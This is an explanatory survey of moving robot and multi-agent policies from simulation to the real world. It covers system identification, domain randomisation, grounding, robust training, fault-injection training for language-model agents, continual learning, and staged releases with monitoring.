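System identification means choosing a simulator's parameters, such as friction, mass and motor delay, so that it reproduces recordings of the real system. An engineer records a robot's states and actions, starts the simulator in the same state and replays the actions. Write sₜ for the recorded state at step t, ŝₜ(θ) for the simulated state with parameters θ, and T for the number of steps. A search program then looks for the θ that minimises

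E(θ) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ(θ) − sₜ‖²

Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the offline replay error and describe it as a cheap way to check a simulator when real tests would be too expensive or dangerous. Engineers often repeat the fit after each round of real tests, because a new policy can reach states that the old recordings don't cover.

A low replay error doesn't prove that the parameters are right. Suppose a real robot accelerates at 2 m/s² when empty. A simulated robot that weighs 10 kg and has a motor force of 20 N matches this exactly, but so does one that weighs 20 kg and has a force of 40 N. Once the robot picks up a 10 kg parcel, the first simulation predicts 1 m/s² and the second 1.33 m/s², so one recording with a known load would distinguish the two simulations. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with joints that nobody moves during recording. For example,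 a video of a closed cupboard is consistent with both a hinged door and a sliding one.

Models of other agents can be ambiguous too. Suppose recordings show robot B giving way in 60 of 100 encounters with robot A. B may give way at random 60% of the time, or it may give way whenever it hears A and have heard A 60 times. Both explanations predict the same success rate in the recorded encounters. If the developer fits A with a louder horn, the first predicts no change and the second predicts that B will give way more often. The developer would have to test the horn in a real corridor to find out which is right.

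To reconstruct a real scene, a program recovers the shapes of objects from photographs or video, assigns them joints, masses and friction, and makes the scene look right from new camera positions. Images reveal shape and appearance much better than mass or friction, but the reconstructed scenes in *DREAM* and *SimFoundry* still predicted robot-arm results well. However, each new scene needs its own reconstruction, and a scan of the corridor doesn't show how robot B makes decisions.

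The most accurate parameters are not always the most useful. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an experiment that chose physical parameters by the resulting controller's performance, which worked better than planning with the most likely values.

### A little practice before the test

A robot policy may score badly in simulation just because simulated images look unfamiliar to it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, from June 2026, therefore gives policies some practice first:

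1. Collect a few demonstrations of each task inside the simulator.
2. Train every policy on these demonstrations for a limited number of steps.
3. Run the usual simulated tests and compare the results with real ones.

In the simulator REALM, this cut the mean maximum rank violation from 0.030 to 0.015 and raised the rank correlation, as reported earlier. The simulator also showed more accurately which disturbances did the most damage, with the average error on that measure falling from 0.110 to 0.041.

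Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it showed the effects of disturbances less accurately than before any practice. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as reworded instructions.

Training policies in the simulator is meant to make the test more accurate, but some policies became worse at stacking a cube. The policy tested in the simulator has also had training that the one on the robot may lack. Another laboratory can't assume that ten is the right number, because the researchers found it by comparing simulated and real results for the same five policies. The gain in average rank correlation equals that from undoing seven swaps of neighbouring policies across four rankings. Noise in the small number of real trials could account for part of the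 gain.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation leaves the simulator's errors in place and trains the agent in many different versions of it. For each training run, a program draws a setting ξ, which might fix the friction, the sensor noise or how often robot B gives way. Let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in version ξ. Ordinary randomisation looks for the policy with the best average over a distribution p:

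max_π E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)]

A more cautious developer can look for the policy that does best in the worst version from a set Ξ:

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ)

These objectives can favour different policies, as an invented example shows:

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Average at equal odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

If world 1 has probability p, A's average score is 2 + 8p and B's is 6 + p, so A is better on average when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. The worst-case rule selects B whatever p is. B scores 3 points less than A if the real world is world 1 and 4 points more if it is world 2.

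Both rules depend on the developer's judgment. To use the average-case rule, the developer must assign each world a probability, perhaps with little evidence. The worst-case rule depends on which worlds the developer includes, and one far-fetched world can reverse the result. If the developer adds a third world where A scores 1 and B scores 0, the worst-case rule switches to A, even if nobody will ever encounter that world.

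An agent that recognised which world it was in could act like A in world 1 and like B in world 2, and would average 8 if the two worlds were equally likely. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method for this called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, a network learns to infer the physical properties of the surroundings, and the policy adjusts its actions to the estimate. But the agent needs some experience of a world before it can recognise that world, and it might crash before then.

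Randomisation needs little or no real data, but too much of it makes agents overcautious, as happened with the cars in Duckietown. Some developers therefore widen the range of settings only as the policy succeeds, or use real recordings to choose the range.

### Grounding

Grounding corrects a simulator by changing the actions it receives. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, explain the standard method, which uses two learned models:

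1. Run the policy in the real setting and record what happens.
2. From these recordings, train a forward model f that predicts the next real state from the current state and action.
3. From simulator data, train an inverse model h that finds the action needed to move the simulator from one state to another.
4. When the policy chooses action a in simulated state s, carry out the replacement action â = h(s, f(s, a)) instead.
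5. Continue training the policy in this corrected simulator.

Suppose a policy commands a 20 cm step, but the real robot moves only 14 cm. The forward model predicts 14 cm, and the inverse model finds the command that moves the simulated robot that far. The policy's 20 cm command now produces a 14 cm step in simulation, so the policy learns to compensate. But grounding can't reproduce an effect that no simulated action causes, such as the real robot drifting sideways when the simulated one can only move straight ahead.

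Turnau and colleagues applied the method to traffic signals, with one agent at each junction. A single pair of models for the whole network can capture how junctions affect each other, but it gets harder to learn as the network grows. Separate models for each junction are easier to learn but ignore neighbouring junctions. As a compromise, they gave each junction its own models, which also receive the observations and actions of nearby junctions.

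Grounding corrects each signal's action on the assumption that neighbouring signals will do what their policies chose. If the program also corrects a neighbour's action in the same step, that assumption is wrong. Turnau and colleagues call this the "cascading invalidation effect". They avoid it by correcting alternate junctions in alternate rounds of training, or reduce it by correcting each junction with a fixed probability at each step. With a probability of one third, the program corrects two given neighbours together in 11% of steps, compared with 64% of steps at a probability of 80%. In a row of three junctions in simulated rain, the average journey took 261 seconds with a correction rate of 20%, 298 seconds with a rate of 80%, and 310 seconds without grounding.

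A second traffic simulator with altered driving conditions stood in for reality. These are the average journey times in seconds, using the random method with a rate of one divided by the number of junctions:

| Test | Training simulator | Second simulator, no grounding | Second simulator, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, rain | 121 | 310 | 263 |
| 3 junctions, snow | 121 | 473 | 456 |
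| 16 junctions, rain | 327 | 486 | 467 |
| 16 junctions, snow | 327 | 593 | 566 |

Grounding closed a quarter of the gap in the first test and between 5% and 12% in the others. These figures are generous because the researchers reported the grounded policy from the training round that did best in the second simulator, whereas they chose the ungrounded policies by their scores in the training simulator. Choosing the best round for a real street would require testing each round's policy on live traffic.

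### Correcting errors or tolerating them

Rafi and colleagues compared 18 remedies in their traffic experiment on ten road networks. The most successful generally estimated what had changed. If signals responded late, for instance, a remedy could predict the traffic at the moment the command would take effect. Delays were the most damaging problem and the one the remedies fixed best. Randomisation and other attempts to make the controller insensitive to a change usually helped less.

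No remedy for faulty observations, different traffic dynamics or a different objective worked everywhere. A method that helped on one network could do harm on another, and with some sensor failures the controller performed worse with any of the remedies than with none. Developers therefore need to test the remedy as well as the original system.

The comparison somewhat favours the estimation methods because, to handle changed traffic dynamics, they used 100 runs in the simulator that stood in for reality, while randomisation used none. Some of their advantage may come from that extra information. Randomisation is still useful to a developer who can't yet collect real data.

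### Robust training for several agents

The worst-case idea extends to several agents through the robust Markov game. A Markov game is a stochastic game in which every agent sees the whole state. The robust version replaces the single transition rule with a set U of possible rules, usually all those within some distance of the simulator's own. Agent i then judges a joint policy π by its expected total reward under the worst rule in the set:

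Vᵢ(π) = min_{P∈U} E_{π,P}[Σₜ γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the joint action at step t, and γ discounts later steps as before. A joint policy is a robust equilibrium if no agent can improve its own worst case by changing only its own policy. The worst case may differ between agents. If A and B are rival courier firms, a sticking door that delays A may help B, so the two may prepare for different conditions.

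Learning such policies can take a great deal of data, because each joint action may have a different result. If each robot has five possible actions, two robots have 25 joint actions in every state, and ten have almost 9.8 million. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for one class of robust games, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of agents, rather than exponentially. In this class, the uncertainty that each agent prepares for depends on the environment and on the combined behaviour of the other agents.

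The proof assumes the learner can sample what happens next from any state and joint action, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital. The equilibrium is also of a weaker kind, in which the agents may need a shared random signal to coordinate. The result doesn't cover the robots at the blind corner, because every agent in a Markov game sees the full state.

The hardware experiments with Duckietown cars and football robots used random variation in training, so they do not test this worst-case theory. Adversarial training is a simpler, related method in which a second agent learns to disturb the first. The developer doesn't need to list bad environments, but still has to decide how strong the disturbances may be.

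### Training language-model agents on faults

Developers can apply randomisation to language-model agents by adding faults to their training examples, such as typing errors, decoy tools, failed calls and misleading prices or names. Zhou and colleagues, who built *AgentRobustBench*, tested this on a model with three billion parameters. They replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones but deliberately left out failed calls, to see whether the training would help with a problem the model had not met. They then compared the result with the same model trained on clean examples:

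| | Clean training | Altered training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Points lost to decoy tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Points lost to misleading names, prices or response times | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Points lost when the first call failed | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The training did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks, and it helped with failed calls although the model had never practised them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had become more persistent. After a failed call, it gave up without making another in about 240 cases, down from 380, but it made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. The benchmark gives both mistakes a score of zero, but more persistence may not be an improvement with a live payment service, where giving up is a nuisance and a wrong call could send money to the wrong account.

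Zhou and colleagues tested the model only on their benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether the training helps in real use. On the benchmark, the model can succeed by calling the right tool again after one error, but a real service might stay down for an hour. To measure the benefit in practice, a developer could randomly split live requests between the two models and count completed tasks and harmful actions.

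The best remedy also depends on how an agent already behaves. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) disturbed eight open-source phone agents in an emulator and found that success rates fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. Delayed or dropped taps did the least damage to most agents, which naturally tried again when the screen didn't change. Changed layouts did much more damage because agents kept tapping where a button used to be. Some agents closed pop-ups correctly but then failed to finish the original task. Training agents to be more persistent would do little to fix these last two failures.

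The same researchers propose a monitor that needs no training. It checks the agent's recent steps for known patterns of failure and triggers a suitable recovery action. They report that it also rescued some failed runs in the undisturbed emulator. The monitor can handle only the patterns its designers thought of, and checking each step may slow the agent down.

Grounding might work for tools too. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model on how real services respond, then changing simulated replies to match. This proposal is untested, and the model would need enough records of rare failures to learn from.

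### Learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives a signal of how well it is doing. They say a fixed policy becomes outdated because conditions and goals change, new situations arise, and the agent's own actions alter its surroundings. They accept that some systems don't need to keep learning, such as a draughts program that already plays perfectly.

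One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and release an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. After one update, the program showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer unwanted interruptions.

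The other main example is Lyft, a ride-hailing company. In 2021, it introduced a program that learns from completed rides which driver to send to each passenger. Lyft's researchers reported millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Both sets of results come from the companies themselves.

Continual learning makes testing harder. At Cursor's pace, there could be 12 to 16 versions of the model in a day, so a week-long safety test would finish long after the version it tested had been replaced. Feedback can also teach the model the wrong thing, as when a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a bug. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and these do far less harm in a code editor than in a hospital corridor.

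### Releasing in stages

Developers can limit these risks by giving a new policy control gradually. The first stage is often "shadow mode", in which the new policy receives the same live observations as the existing system, but only the existing system acts. The developer records what the new policy would have done. This can reveal unreadable sensor data, slow decisions and clearly forbidden actions before the new policy controls anything.

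However, shadow mode is a log-based test, so if the new policy would have advanced where the existing one waited, the record doesn't show whether robot B would have given way.

The next stage is a small trial in which the new policy has real control, perhaps of a few robots, with a quick way to restore the old policy. Small trials often miss rare failures. If n independent runs produce no collisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is about 3/n. So 300 runs without a collision show only that the rate is probably below 1%, and about 30,000 are needed to show that it is probably below one in 10,000.

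Monitoring continues as the release grows. The developer decides in advance which results will stop the release, and keeps some robots on the old policy for comparison. Without them, the developer could not tell whether a fall in success came from the new software or from a busier week in the hospital. The monitoring should also cover the other agents, because a new robot can improve its own delivery times by making the others wait.

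### When the other agents adapt

Even a careful trial can give misleading results when the new and old systems interact. Suppose a ride-hailing company gives half its requests to a new matching program and half to the old one, and both use the same drivers. If the new program takes the nearest drivers first, its passengers wait less partly because the other passengers wait longer. The trial would show an advantage for the new program even if the average wait for all passengers stayed the same.

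Before launching its new program globally, Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate a whole market between the old and new programs. All passengers use the same program at any one time, so the two programs don't compete for drivers. Effects of one period can still carry over into the next, since drivers start where the previous program left them. Short periods also miss slow changes, such as drivers learning over several weeks where the new program sends the best fares.

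A new policy can also fail simply because there are more copies of it. In an invented version of the corridor example, the existing robots deliver on time in 80% of runs and give way to a newcomer 95% of the time. The new policy always advances, so two newcomers that meet always fail. If x is the share of encounters that a newcomer has with other newcomers, its success rate is

0.95(1 − x)

In a trial where 5% of the robots use the new policy, those robots succeed about 90% of the time and look better than the existing ones. The advantage disappears once more than about 16% of the robots use the new policy, and if all of them use it, none succeeds.

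Suppose the hospital stops at 10%, where newcomers still succeed 85.5% of the time. The firm that makes the other robots then notices that they keep losing time and updates them to give way only 60% of the time. The newcomers' success rate falls to 54%, although their software and number haven't changed, and a trial that ended before the update would have been judged a success.

A developer can detect both effects by giving the new policy to all the robots in some hospitals and none in others, and running the trial long enough for other firms to respond. This is expensive, and a bad policy does its full harm to the hospitals that receive it. Encounters in the same hospital also influence one another, so a million encounters across ten hospitals provide closer to ten independent results than a million.
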